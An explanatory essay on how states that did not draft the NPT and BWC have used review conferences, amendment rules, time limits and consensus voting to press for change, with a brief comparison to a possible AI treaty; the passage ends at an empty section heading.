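# Review Conferences as a Voice for States That Did Not Draft the Treaty

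## Treaties written by two powers and joined by the rest

A review conference is a periodic meeting at which all the parties to a treaty assess how it is working and try to agree on further steps. Two of the best-known series are those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which limits which states may have nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans biological weapons for everyone. The United States and the Soviet Union, the drafting powers, wrote most of both texts, and nearly every other state has since joined. The non-drafting states, which had little or no control over the wording, have used the conferences to ask for more than the treaties provide.

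Their experience is relevant to a possible treaty on advanced artificial intelligence. If a few leading powers write one and then invite all other states to sign, those states will again complain that they had no part in writing it, and the easiest response will be a clause promising regular review. How well that clause would address the complaint depends on what reviews have achieved for such states in the past.

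### What the treaties require

The NPT divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others, which join as non-nuclear-weapon states. The first group is the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), the United Kingdom, France and China. The full text is in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Under Article II, the rest promise not to receive or make them. Under Article III, they also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

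In exchange, Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The non-nuclear states' obligations are much more precise. A non-nuclear state has eighteen months from the start of talks with the IAEA to bring its safeguards agreement into force. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, provides for no inspections, and refers only to ending the arms race "at an early date".

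The BWC puts the same duties on all its parties. Each promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. Parties also had to destroy or convert existing stocks within nine months of the Convention's entry into force, and promised to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Enforcement is unequal. The Convention has no inspectors, and a party that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom each have a veto.

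### Who wrote them

Both texts came out of a disarmament committee in Geneva. In the 1960s it had eighteen members: five Western states, five from the Soviet bloc, and eight non-aligned or neutral ones (Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, now Egypt). According to the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev's *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), the committee worked by consensus under two permanent co-chairs, the United States and the Soviet Union. In practice the co-chairs agreed on a text with each other before bringing it to the others.

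A small Soviet-American group drafted the core of the NPT outside the committee. The group met in New York from late September 1966 almost until Christmas, usually in the hotel room of the chief American negotiator, William Foster. By December it had settled Articles I and II, and their wording went into the final treaty unchanged. American officials had to persuade their NATO allies to accept the text, and West German worries affected the whole negotiation. The non-aligned members had no comparable influence on the talks.

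On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs gave the committee separate but identical drafts. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a National Security Archive collection of declassified American documents with commentary, shows that the co-chairs had left Article III blank because they could not agree on safeguards, and that the drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble.

Mexico was the first government to propose a separate article on disarmament. According to a formerly secret official history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), the co-chairs reworked a set of Mexican amendments on peaceful uses, peaceful nuclear explosions, disarmament and regional nuclear-free zones. They then held the amendments back because Moscow refused to submit them until the safeguards article was ready. The amendments became Articles IV to VII of the draft of 18 January 1968.

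ACRONYM Reports' *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), from a British disarmament institute, describes the superpowers negotiating Article VI and imposing it on everyone else, while the National Security Archive credits Mexico and other non-aligned states with bringing it about. Both accounts seem right, since Mexico got disarmament into the operative text, and the United States and the Soviet Union decided how little it would commit them to.

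Other critics got less. Brazil's ambassador attacked the August draft within about a week as one-sided because it did nothing about the growth of the nuclear powers' own stockpiles. India asked for changes that American officials considered non-negotiable. The committee ran on consensus, so the co-chairs found a way around these objections. In August 1967, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Soviet co-chair, Alexei Roshchin, told Foster that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity, but that he saw no problem in the co-chairs reporting their text to the UN General Assembly along with the state of the debate. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968), which the American side passed to the Soviet side, followed this approach. It noted that delegations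 had differed and provided for the co-chairs to send the report on in the committee's name.

Non-nuclear states also tried to organise outside the committee. In December 1967 a group of 21 countries proposed a conference of their own for the following March, to discuss security guarantees and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Washington and Moscow opposed it. Delegates from Brazil and Nigeria complained of the "run-around" they had received in Geneva. The American ambassador to the UN then agreed to support the conference if it moved to August, after the General Assembly's session on the treaty.

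The General Assembly commended the NPT on 12 June 1968 with 95 votes in favour. The IAEA lists four states against (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstaining. Brazil, Burma and India, three of the eight non-aligned members of the drafting committee, abstained.

Many non-drafting states were still content. Ireland had begun the UN campaign for such a treaty at the end of the 1950s, and its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, held that once the superpowers had agreed, everyone should sign without haggling over details, according to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. American allies also had a kind of access that Burma did not. West Germany, which was not on the committee, and Italy got the United States to drop its demand for a permanent treaty and accept a 25-year term with a decision on extension at the end.

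The BWC began with a British proposal on 10 July 1969 to ban biological weapons alone and leave the harder problem of chemical weapons for later. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty for both and submitted their own draft that September. The deadlock lasted until 30 March 1971, when the Soviet side accepted a treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins. The co-chairs then worked out a common text, as they had for the NPT, and submitted identical drafts on 5 August, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the Convention.

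Britain had started the process but did not control the outcome. Five days after the joint drafts appeared, according to the CBW Events chronology, the British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, reminded the committee that his government wanted the ban to be as comprehensive as possible and to cover the use of biological weapons. The final Article I covers developing, making and keeping them, but has no separate ban on use.

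The committee had grown to 26 members by then, but only twelve states, none of them non-aligned, sponsored the final draft of 28 September 1971. The text, reprinted in a legal journal as *United Nations* (1971), lists them as the Soviet Union and six of its allies, and the United States and four other NATO members. The General Assembly nevertheless approved the draft by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining. China had taken no part in the talks and did not sign at the time; its representative called the Convention a "sham" in 1972. The BWC's authorship was about as narrow as the NPT's, but the treaty met much less resistance, probably because its obligations were the same for every party.

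### What a state that joins later can do

Most parties joined a treaty whose text was already finished. The NPT Briefing Book's *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019) counts 97 parties to the NPT at the end of 1975 and 141 at the end of 1990. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 191 states have joined, so about half joined after 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* gives 189 parties to the BWC. A government that joins a finished treaty can accept the text as it stands. If it wants something different, it has four other options, three of which achieve almost nothing.

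A state that did not draft a treaty can stay out of it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three now have nuclear weapons. But staying out can put foreign aid and cooperation at risk. In 1967 Canada's envoy in Delhi told the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that if India refused to sign, the Canadian parliament would probably demand a review of economic aid and nuclear cooperation. Gandhi replied that India had to keep its options open because China and Pakistan were on its borders. Smaller and poorer states with no weapons option to protect had much less reason to take such a risk.

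Both treaties let a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and organisations disagree on how to count it. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, by the disarmament advocacy group Reaching Critical Will, lists 190 ratifications and 189 remaining parties.

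A state that did not draft the NPT can propose an amendment. The amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. A majority that includes those same states must then ratify it before it takes effect, and it applies only to parties that ratify it. A country that wanted a disarmament deadline in Article VI would therefore need all five nuclear-weapon states to vote for it and ratify it.

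The BWC's rule is looser. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, and no state has a veto. But it binds only the states that accept it, so states whose behaviour it is meant to change can decline it. The parties had not amended the Convention by January 2021, when the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021) wrote the introductory note to it for the UN's legal library.

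Last, a state that did not draft the treaty can press for change at a review conference. Both treaties provide for one five years after entry into force, a provision that was itself bargained over, and the parties to both have continued to hold them. A conference can adopt a final document in which the parties assess the past and make commitments about the future, but it cannot rewrite an article. The value of these commitments is disputed.

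### Legitimacy, exit and voice

The complaint about narrow authorship concerns legitimacy, meaning whether states have good reason to accept the rules they live under, beyond fear of what happens if they refuse. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that a weak state's signature is not enough to show legitimacy, because powerful states can make the consequences of refusal so severe that its consent means little. Canada tried this in its message to India, but it failed on a country of India's size. Buchanan and Keohane instead judge an institution by what it achieves compared with the feasible alternatives, and by whether it stays open to challenge and revision. Daniel Bodansky, in *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999), similarly distinguishes authority based on how states make decisions from authority based on how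 well the decisions turn out.

Two sources of legitimacy matter here, fair participation and good results. A treaty written by two powers starts out weak on participation, so its defenders usually point to results. President Johnson (1967) did so in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, on the day the joint NPT draft appeared. He argued that the issue was now whether to stop a bad situation from getting worse, and no longer that some nations had nuclear weapons and others did not.

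There is a fair case for the NPT on that measure. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought as many as fifteen countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive counts five that did so after the treaty opened for signature, one of which, South Africa, later gave them up. How much credit the treaty deserves is uncertain. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whom the Archive cites, thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival at home may have mattered more. Using results to make up for participation is also difficult because many non-nuclear states count disarmament among the results they signed up for. If Article VI brings no progress on disarmament, they have a grievance about results as well as about not having drafted the treaty.

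The economist Albert Hirschman drew the other useful distinction in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People whom a firm or an organisation serves badly can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it from inside, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave makes a complaint harder to ignore, but if leaving is easy, the most demanding members leave first and those who remain complain less effectively.

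Both effects show up in the NPT. Italy and West Germany asked for a time limit while they could still refuse to sign and the United States badly wanted their signatures, and they got it. India, one of the most determined critics of the two-class structure, stayed out, so it has never been able to back its objections with a party's vote at a review conference. A state that has joined is in a weaker position than Italy was in 1967, because the exit clause is meant for emergencies and few people would believe a threat to use it over slow progress on disarmament.

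What remains is voice, and three tests can show whether it amounts to much:

1. *Agenda.* Can non-drafting states get their concerns discussed, including ones the drafting powers would rather avoid? This is the easiest to pass, since a determined delegation can usually raise a subject.
2. *New commitments.* Can they obtain promises that go beyond the original text? A promise that the drafting powers already meant to make is weak evidence of voice, so it matters who asked for it and who resisted.
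3. *Keeping.* Do the drafting powers then do what they promised? Here too motive muddies things, because a state may carry out a commitment for reasons that have nothing to do with the conference where it made it.

Mexico's campaign of 1967 and 1968 roughly illustrates how the tests can give different results. Mexico got disarmament onto the agenda even though the two co-chairs had left it out of their articles. It also obtained a commitment, though the co-chairs reworked its form. The parties have argued at review conferences ever since about whether the co-chairs have kept Article VI.

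## How review and time limits got into the treaties

### The review clause

The NPT's review conference began as an American proposal. The first American draft, of 17 August 1965, let the parties meet some years after the treaty took effect to judge how well it was working, and left the number of years blank. The draft's operative articles promised no cuts in existing nuclear arsenals. According to Timerbaev, the American delegate explained that the conference was a response to the many governments that wanted such cuts to go with the ban on new arsenals.

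The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 had a clause on amendments, which the American draft lacked, but did not provide for a conference. Under that clause, an amendment would bind every party once a majority, including all the nuclear parties, approved it. On 3 March 1966 the United Arab Republic proposed that the treaty include both an amendment clause and a conference. Non-nuclear governments saw both as ways to wear down the division between nuclear haves and have-nots.

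The two powers settled the matter with a trade in their private talks of 1966. Soviet negotiators at first maintained that no review was necessary. According to the internal history of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Foster headed, they gave way when the Americans accepted their amendment rule, which Foster did reluctantly. The states outside the talks got a review conference, but the amendment rule gave the nuclear powers a veto over any change to the text, and the other states objected. In October 1967 Romania proposed that an amendment should at least apply only to parties that ratify it. The co-chairs accepted this in January 1968, but the veto stayed.

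They also had to agree on what the conference was for. On 5 December 1966 the Soviet side proposed a meeting in Geneva, five years after entry into force, that would assess the treaty without weakening the obligations of either class of state. Timerbaev writes that Moscow feared a conference might reopen the basic bargain. In his reply of 8 December, Foster dropped the condition about obligations and proposed that the conference check whether the treaty was achieving its purposes. The joint draft of 24 August 1967 kept close to the American wording, but at Soviet insistence it had the conference review the treaty's provisions as well as its purposes, presumably so that discussion of the aims would also cover the bans.

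That draft provided for a single conference. Several governments wanted a series, and one of the most persistent was Japan, which had no seat on the Geneva committee. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), a collection of declassified American documents, includes the record of a May 1967 meeting in Tokyo at which the foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told Foster that periodic conferences would let the non-nuclear nations satisfy themselves that the nuclear ones had kept their commitments. Foster answered that he could not put specific disarmament measures into the text and "still get a meaningful treaty". He offered to insert a statement of intentions and let the review conference look into progress, in place of the commitments Japan wanted.

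In December 1967 Moscow instructed its delegation to oppose review conferences every five years, on the grounds that they would destabilise the treaty. Its fallback was that any conference after the first would need the agreement of a majority of the parties and of the depositary governments, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which hold the treaty's official documents. Sweden proposed the compromise on 8 February 1968. The first conference is compulsory, and a majority of the parties can obtain further ones at five-year intervals by submitting a proposal to the depositaries, whose consent is not needed.

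Britain, a nuclear power that had little part in writing the core text, made the last change. On 23 January 1968 its minister for disarmament, Fred Mulley, proposed that reviews should also cover the purposes of the preamble, because it went further on disarmament than the new Article VI and in more detail. Italy supported him. A preamble creates no obligations by itself, but under the amended clause a conference has to examine whether the parties are achieving its aims. Sweden made this more useful by adding a paragraph to the preamble that recalled an earlier pledge to seek an end to all nuclear tests. Although non-nuclear states could not get a test ban into the articles, they got the subject into the mandate of every review conference.

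### The twenty-five-year term

Both powers wanted a permanent treaty. Their separate drafts of 1965 and their joint draft of August 1967 all had unlimited duration, though they allowed states to withdraw in an emergency.

Italy, an American ally, was the first to push for a time limit. In the summer of 1965 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested that non-nuclear states renounce nuclear weapons for a fixed period, which would put pressure on the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament. The American delegation supported this as a temporary measure, and the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, strongly favoured it. The non-aligned members of the committee opposed it because it put obligations only on non-nuclear states.

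In the allied consultations over the treaty, Italy and Japan asked for a right to withdraw if five years passed without progress towards nuclear disarmament. Rusk, the American secretary of state, and Foster told the Italian ambassador in February 1967 that the Soviet Union would never accept this, and Rusk remarked that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of non-proliferation. According to the agency's history, Washington tried to deal with the problem by providing for the review conference, but this did not entirely satisfy the non-nuclear countries. In Hirschman's terms, the conference offered Italy and Japan voice instead of the exit they had asked for.

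Italy tried again on 24 October 1967, two months after the joint draft appeared, proposing that the treaty last for an unspecified number of years and then renew automatically for every state that had not given six months' notice. Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister, suggested five-year periods in a letter to Rusk the same month. In November the Swiss representative at the UN argued in a memorandum to Roshchin that nuclear science and its military and economic consequences were changing too fast for any state to commit itself permanently. The Swiss wanted a fixed term, with a conference at the end to judge the treaty and decide on renewal.

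At least one senior American had already reached a similar view. In August 1966 Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, cabled from Geneva to suggest a term of five or ten years, with a conference in the last six months to decide on renewal. He reasoned that a limited term would be easier to accept for potential nuclear states that feared giving up the bomb for ever, and for West Germany in particular. Washington acted on the idea only after it saw, in the autumn of 1967, how little its allies liked a permanent treaty.

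The draft of 18 January 1968 contained what became Article X.2. Twenty-five years after entry into force, a conference would decide by a majority of the parties whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The clause did not change after that. Timerbaev writes that Italy's texts had no influence on the co-chairs, but he also calls the result an uneasy compromise between nuclear and non-nuclear governments. The second description is more plausible, since the co-chairs wanted a permanent treaty and had no other reason to limit its duration.

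Article X.2 gave Italy much less than it had asked for. The Italian text would have let each government leave at the end of each term. Instead, the parties decide by majority vote how long to extend the treaty for everyone, and ending it is not an option. In 1995 they used that vote to make the treaty permanent.

The motives for a time limit were mixed. ACRONYM Reports describes West European negotiators who doubted that the treaty would stop the spread of nuclear weapons and did not want to be bound permanently if other states built them. The Swiss memorandum and the allied consultations tied the time limit to disarmament. According to Timerbaev, many in Geneva also suspected that Italy was speaking for West Germany, the country Moscow most wanted to keep from getting the bomb.

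### A time limit as a way of learning

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001) argues that a limited term followed by renegotiation can be the rational choice when governments do not know how an agreement will divide its gains and can find out only by living under it.

In the simplest form of her model, two risk-averse states choose between one agreement covering two periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. Suppose both expect to share the gains equally, but the first period shows that one of them is getting four-fifths. Under the long agreement, the other state must either accept this or break its word, which would also hurt it. Under the short ones, the two can reset the division. Renegotiation has drawbacks too, but risk-averse states are willing to accept them because it insures them against an unequal division.

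Whether it is worth paying for depends on two things. One is what Koremenos calls agreement uncertainty, meaning how widely the possible divisions of the gains vary. More of it makes renegotiation more valuable. The other is noise, meaning how much other events affect the outcomes that governments observe. More of it makes renegotiation less valuable, because a trial period teaches less. A standard formula for learning from evidence, simpler than her model, shows why. If an observed outcome is the sum of the agreement's effect and unrelated noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the share of any surprise that governments should put down to the agreement is

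$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the agreement's effect and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the surprise is information about the agreement. If the noise has nine times the variance, only a tenth is.

In the fuller version of the model, which has no end date, states can choose a limited agreement first and a permanent one once they have learned enough. The NPT, Koremenos's case study, roughly followed this pattern. Governments in 1968 did not know who would join, how the treaty would affect their security, or whether it would hold back their nuclear industries. Some West Europeans feared that it would obstruct European integration, but experience showed that it did not. The review conferences gave the parties regular occasions to assess how the treaty was working.

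The drafting record supports much of this. Fisher's cable and the Swiss memorandum both treat a limited term as a way to bring in states that could not foresee the consequences of joining. The length of the NPT's term is harder to explain. *Networked Nonproliferation* reports, from Koremenos's own figures, that about half of international security treaties have a limited term and that the average is five years. The NPT's was five times as long. This may be partly because a country can decide against building a bomb for many reasons unrelated to the treaty, so five years of restraint would have shown little about the treaty's effect. The drafting powers' preference for a permanent treaty was probably the larger reason.

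Koremenos's model fits renegotiation less well. In the model, states use the break between agreements to reset the division of gains, but Article X.2 lets the parties decide only how long the treaty lasts. A non-nuclear state dissatisfied with progress on disarmament could not reopen Article VI when the term ran out. It could at most ask for something in return for its vote.

### Mexico, Sweden and the disarmament article

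Article VI came out of the same kind of bargaining over substance, well before the treaty had any parties to hold a conference. Mexico was the first government to draft a disarmament article, but the United Arab Republic had already asked for a separate article in March 1966. That August, the eight non-aligned members of the committee jointly asked for concrete steps towards disarmament, either in the treaty or alongside it.

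The drafting powers preferred to keep disarmament in the preamble. In April 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, warned Rusk that non-nuclear countries had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Owen and Fisher both thought a stronger preamble would help. On 16 September Rusk told Miki that he could not accept disarmament as "a legal requirement" of the treaty.

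Two days later Mexico circulated its draft articles, and on 19 September its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, presented them to the committee. The disarmament article took much of its language from the co-chairs' preamble and turned it into a duty. Washington and Moscow had already endorsed the aims, so the article was awkward to refuse. Burr prints the article's English text, which differs from the final Article VI on nearly every point.

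| | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | Article VI as adopted, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | Each nuclear-weapon state | Every party |
| How quickly | "with all speed and perseverance" | "at an early date", for ending the arms race only |
| To what end | "to arrive at further agreements" | "effective measures" |
| On which subjects | A ban on all nuclear tests; an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons; destruction of stockpiles; removal of nuclear weapons and delivery vehicles from national arsenals; a treaty on general disarmament | An end to the nuclear arms race; nuclear disarmament; a treaty on general disarmament |

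Both texts include the duty to negotiate "in good faith". The biggest loss was the list of specific measures, which a later conference could have checked item by item, asking whether talks on a test ban had started or whether production had stopped. The phrase "effective measures" lets the nuclear powers choose what to talk about. The co-chairs argued that naming particular measures would be counterproductive and might wreck the agreement. Spreading the duty to all the parties also weakened it, because a nuclear-weapon state can reply that disarmament is every party's responsibility.

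Sweden regained a little of what had been lost. The co-chairs' version of 18 January 1968 had no time reference and mentioned only "disarmament". On 8 February, along with its compromise on review conferences, Sweden proposed the phrase that became "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". The co-chairs included both in their draft of 11 March. Without the second change, the article would have explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons only in connection with the arms race.

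Romania went further and asked for a duty to take concrete steps within five years. The Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia in early March 1968, and the other members sided with Moscow. According to Timerbaev, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov sounded out the Americans on 31 May about restoring a list of measures, including the destruction of all stockpiles. They objected, and he dropped the idea so as not to delay the treaty.

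Non-nuclear states failed to get security guarantees into the treaty. Nigeria proposed an article promising help to a state under nuclear attack, and the United Arab Republic and Romania proposed articles against using nuclear weapons on states that had none. The Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker recounts in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) that the nuclear powers kept both ideas out. They offered a Security Council resolution instead, which passed on 19 June 1968 with ten votes in favour and five abstentions. To calm the discontent, they also added a paragraph to the preamble recalling the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

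Mexico's article is therefore good evidence of voice, within limits. Rusk had ruled out a legal requirement in September 1967, and four months later the draft contained one, though he had not changed his mind about disarmament. Burr's documents show that the two powers accepted the article mainly to win support for the treaty, and found it tolerable because a test ban and a halt to the production of bomb material were already on the agenda for negotiation. They also knew how hard their critics would push. Sweden had publicly called for talks on three other disarmament measures alongside the treaty talks, then privately told the Americans that governments did not have to adopt those measures together with the treaty.

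Inattention may have helped too. *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* notes that the negotiators had little concern for Article VI compared with safeguards and nuclear sharing in NATO. This would explain both why Mexico got its article and why the wording stayed so loose.

### The biological convention and the Outer Space Treaty

The BWC's review clause, Article XII, follows the NPT's closely. It requires a conference in Geneva five years after the Convention's entry into force, or sooner if a majority of the parties ask for one. The conference is to review the Convention's operation and make sure that the parties are realising the purposes of the preamble and the provisions, including those on chemical weapons negotiations, which Britain's proposal had put off. The article's last sentence, which has no counterpart in the NPT, requires the review to "take into account any new scientific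 and technological developments relevant to the Convention".

That sentence suits a treaty that bans agents by purpose and quantity rather than by a fixed list. New laboratory techniques can produce things that nobody had in mind in 1971, and the parties need an occasion to agree on whether the ban covers them. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor and came out of the same Geneva committee, already required its review conference to consider relevant technological developments.

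In other ways Article XII is weaker than the NPT's clause. It provides for one conference and has no procedure for calling another, so the later ones have depended on decisions by the parties. The Convention is also of unlimited duration, so the parties that had not drafted it never had an expiry date to bargain over, as their counterparts in the NPT did.

The Outer Space Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and on celestial bodies, has no review clause. President Johnson called for such a treaty on 7 May 1966, and it came out of rival American and Soviet drafts. The General Assembly approved it by acclamation that December, and it opened for signature on 27 January 1967, during the NPT talks. It has rules on amendment and withdrawal, but a party that thinks the treaty is working badly has no right to a meeting of the parties. It can raise the matter in the UN's committee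 on outer space, whose membership differs from the treaty's.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the NPT, the Seabed Treaty and the BWC each contain a promise to keep negotiating about something the drafters had not settled, while the Outer Space Treaty does not. A review conference is a natural place to ask what became of that promise. Four treaties are too few to prove this explanation, though, and by 1971 the review clause may simply have become standard wording in Geneva.

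## How a review conference works and what its decisions are worth in law

Neither treaty explains how to run a review conference. The NPT gives the purpose and the interval, the BWC gives less, and the parties have settled the rest by agreement and habit. NPT conferences now meet at UN headquarters in New York with UN staff, but they are not UN meetings, according to the European Leadership Network's *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021). The parties set the rules and pay the costs.

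### From the preparatory committee to the last day

An NPT review cycle takes up four years out of every five. In each of the three years before a conference, a preparatory committee usually meets for two weeks, first in Vienna, then in Geneva, then in New York, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. Every party can now attend, but the committee that prepared the first conference had only 26 members, and 32 by its last session, according to the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (1975). All of them had a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors or on the disarmament committee in Geneva. Most parties therefore had no say in the first rules for reviewing a treaty they had not written.

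The preparatory committee has to agree on dates, officers, draft rules and a provisional agenda, and it usually does. Since 1995 the parties have also expected it to discuss the substance and send recommendations to the conference, but it has never agreed on any. No session since 2002 has adopted even a factual summary of its discussions, because governments do not want to accept wording early that others can quote back at them later. The chairs therefore publish summaries under their own names. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) begins with a warning that it is not agreed language.

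By custom the parties fill the main offices from three groups, Western, Eastern European and non-aligned, which correspond to the membership of the eighteen-nation committee of the 1960s. The non-aligned group, usually called the Non-Aligned Movement, nominates the president of the conference and the chair of the third preparatory session, who then chairs the conference's committee on disarmament. Nuclear-weapon states do not hold these posts. This gives non-drafting states an advantage, because the president and the chairs write the drafts that everyone else must respond to.

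The conference lasts four weeks. It opens with three to five days of general debate, in which foreign ministers and ambassadors give prepared speeches. The work then moves to three main committees, one on disarmament and security guarantees, one on non-proliferation and regional questions, and one on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Until 1985 disarmament and non-proliferation shared a committee. Each main committee usually has a smaller subsidiary body for a contested subject, such as a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Towards the end of the committees' first week, the chairs release draft reports drawing on the debates and the parties' working papers, and delegations negotiate over them for the next week.

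The main committees are supposed to adopt reports for the president to combine, but none has adopted a substantive report since 2000. Even when the committee on peaceful uses comes close, its members hold back because they do not want to settle one subject while the others are open. The chairs instead pass their unagreed drafts to the president, who produces a combined text for the last week.

From this point, much of the negotiating takes place in private. The president consults the governments that object most and may ask individual ambassadors to settle particular paragraphs. Several presidents have also convened groups of 15 to 25 states they considered influential or representative. In 2022, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, delegates discussed the president's draft in closed plenary sessions while a Finnish ambassador, Jarmo Viinanen, led talks among a smaller group.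 States left out of such groups have complained about the lack of transparency. Their complaint carries weight because the committees, where every party has a seat and the debate is public, no longer produce agreed text.

On the last day, the president decides whether to put the text forward. Hassan Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) describes this as one of the president's strongest powers, because a government that has been objecting in private must then openly block the text or let it pass. In 2026 the president had no agreement and chose not to put the text forward. A conference that fails to agree on substance still adopts a procedural report recording who attended, who held office and which papers the parties submitted.

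Some outcomes fall between success and failure. In 2010 the parties adopted a plan for future action by consensus, while the president issued the assessment of the past on his own authority. *The False Binary* (2026), by the London think tank BASIC, argues that the NPT's review clause leaves room for more outcomes than a single consensus document. The text of the clause supports this, since it requires the parties to hold a review but does not mention a final document.

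Non-nuclear states have tried to make the process more open. The chair of a working group on reform, which met in July 2023, recommended that the president circulate a draft by the end of the second week, so that delegations had time to study it. The chair also wanted the nuclear-weapon states to report in a standard form on matters such as warhead numbers, modernisation plans and military stocks of nuclear material, and to answer questions about their reports in open session. The parties did not agree to this in 2023. In 2025 they came close to adopting a package of reforms, but according to Arms Control Today's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, disputes among some of the nuclear-armed parties, including China, emerged on the final day and prevented its adoption.

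### A voting rule that nobody uses

The rules of procedure allow a vote if consensus fails. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the rules drawn up for the 2026 conference. Under Rule 28, the parties should make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they cannot, the president must defer the vote for 48 hours and keep trying for consensus. After that, the conference can adopt a text if two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, are in favour and those votes come from a majority of the states taking part. Each party has one vote.

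The 2026 conference accepted the credentials of 131 parties. With that many present, a text would have needed at least 66 votes in favour and at least two for every one against. The five nuclear-weapon states and their formal allies together have roughly forty votes, so about eighty would have been enough to outvote them. The non-aligned group is the largest in the treaty, as it noted in a 2024 statement to the NPT Preparatory Committee. On paper, non-drafting states could therefore adopt a disarmament text over the opposition of every nuclear-weapon state.

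The parties have never tried to adopt a final document by vote. VCDNP's explanation is partly practical. Delegations usually change the text until the final hours, but a vote on the last afternoon would require a finished text two days earlier. This obstacle is not very serious, because a majority that wanted a vote could plan for one in the third week. The stronger reason is that most parties think a divided vote would weaken whatever they adopted and damage the treaty. They seriously discussed voting only in 1995, when the treaty obliged them to decide on its extension.

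The parties also avoid voting on matters that a simple majority could settle. They did not vote in 2005 or at the 2007 preparatory committee, when a dispute over the agenda halted the meeting. In 2026 the Netherlands proposed holding the next conference a year early, in 2030, and the president dropped the idea, saying it lacked consensus, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026). Four states that objected to Iran's election as a vice-president dissociated themselves from the decision instead of forcing a ballot, and the secretariat recorded this in a footnote.

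Consensus is also normal in the neighbouring institutions. The UN General Assembly explicitly required the committee that became the Conference on Disarmament, the main negotiating body in Geneva, to work by consensus (UNODA 2026). Diplomats who spend their careers there bring its habits to New York. The official UN account of the 2022 conference, *Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference Ends without Adopting Substantive Outcome Document*, describes adoption as requiring consensus and does not mention the second half of Rule 28. Russia was the only state to oppose the text that year, and its objection was enough to block it.

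Consensus gives every party the same power to block, but it mostly helps states that are content with things as they are, because a single objection can stop any new commitment. If a conference fails, non-nuclear states still have inspectors in their nuclear plants, while Article VI still sets no deadlines for the nuclear-weapon states. Small states are also less able to use the veto. Michal Onderco (2019), in *Variation in delegation size in multilateral diplomacy*, argues that only a few especially relevant countries can block a text in practice, since a minor state that stands alone faces heavy pressure to give way.

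The BWC works in the same way. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of talks in August 2026 on a report to the next review conference. Niger asked for equitable geographical representation in choosing the experts for a proposed scientific advisory body. Many delegations supported the wording, but the passage stayed unresolved because the United States alone did not join the consensus. Niger got its proposal discussed and persuaded the chair to take up the sections of text in the order it suggested, but it could not get the proposal adopted.

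A majority vote would also have drawbacks for the majority. The outvoted states would feel free to ignore the result, and under the law of treaties, a text adopted over their objections would carry little weight in interpreting the treaty.

### Who takes part

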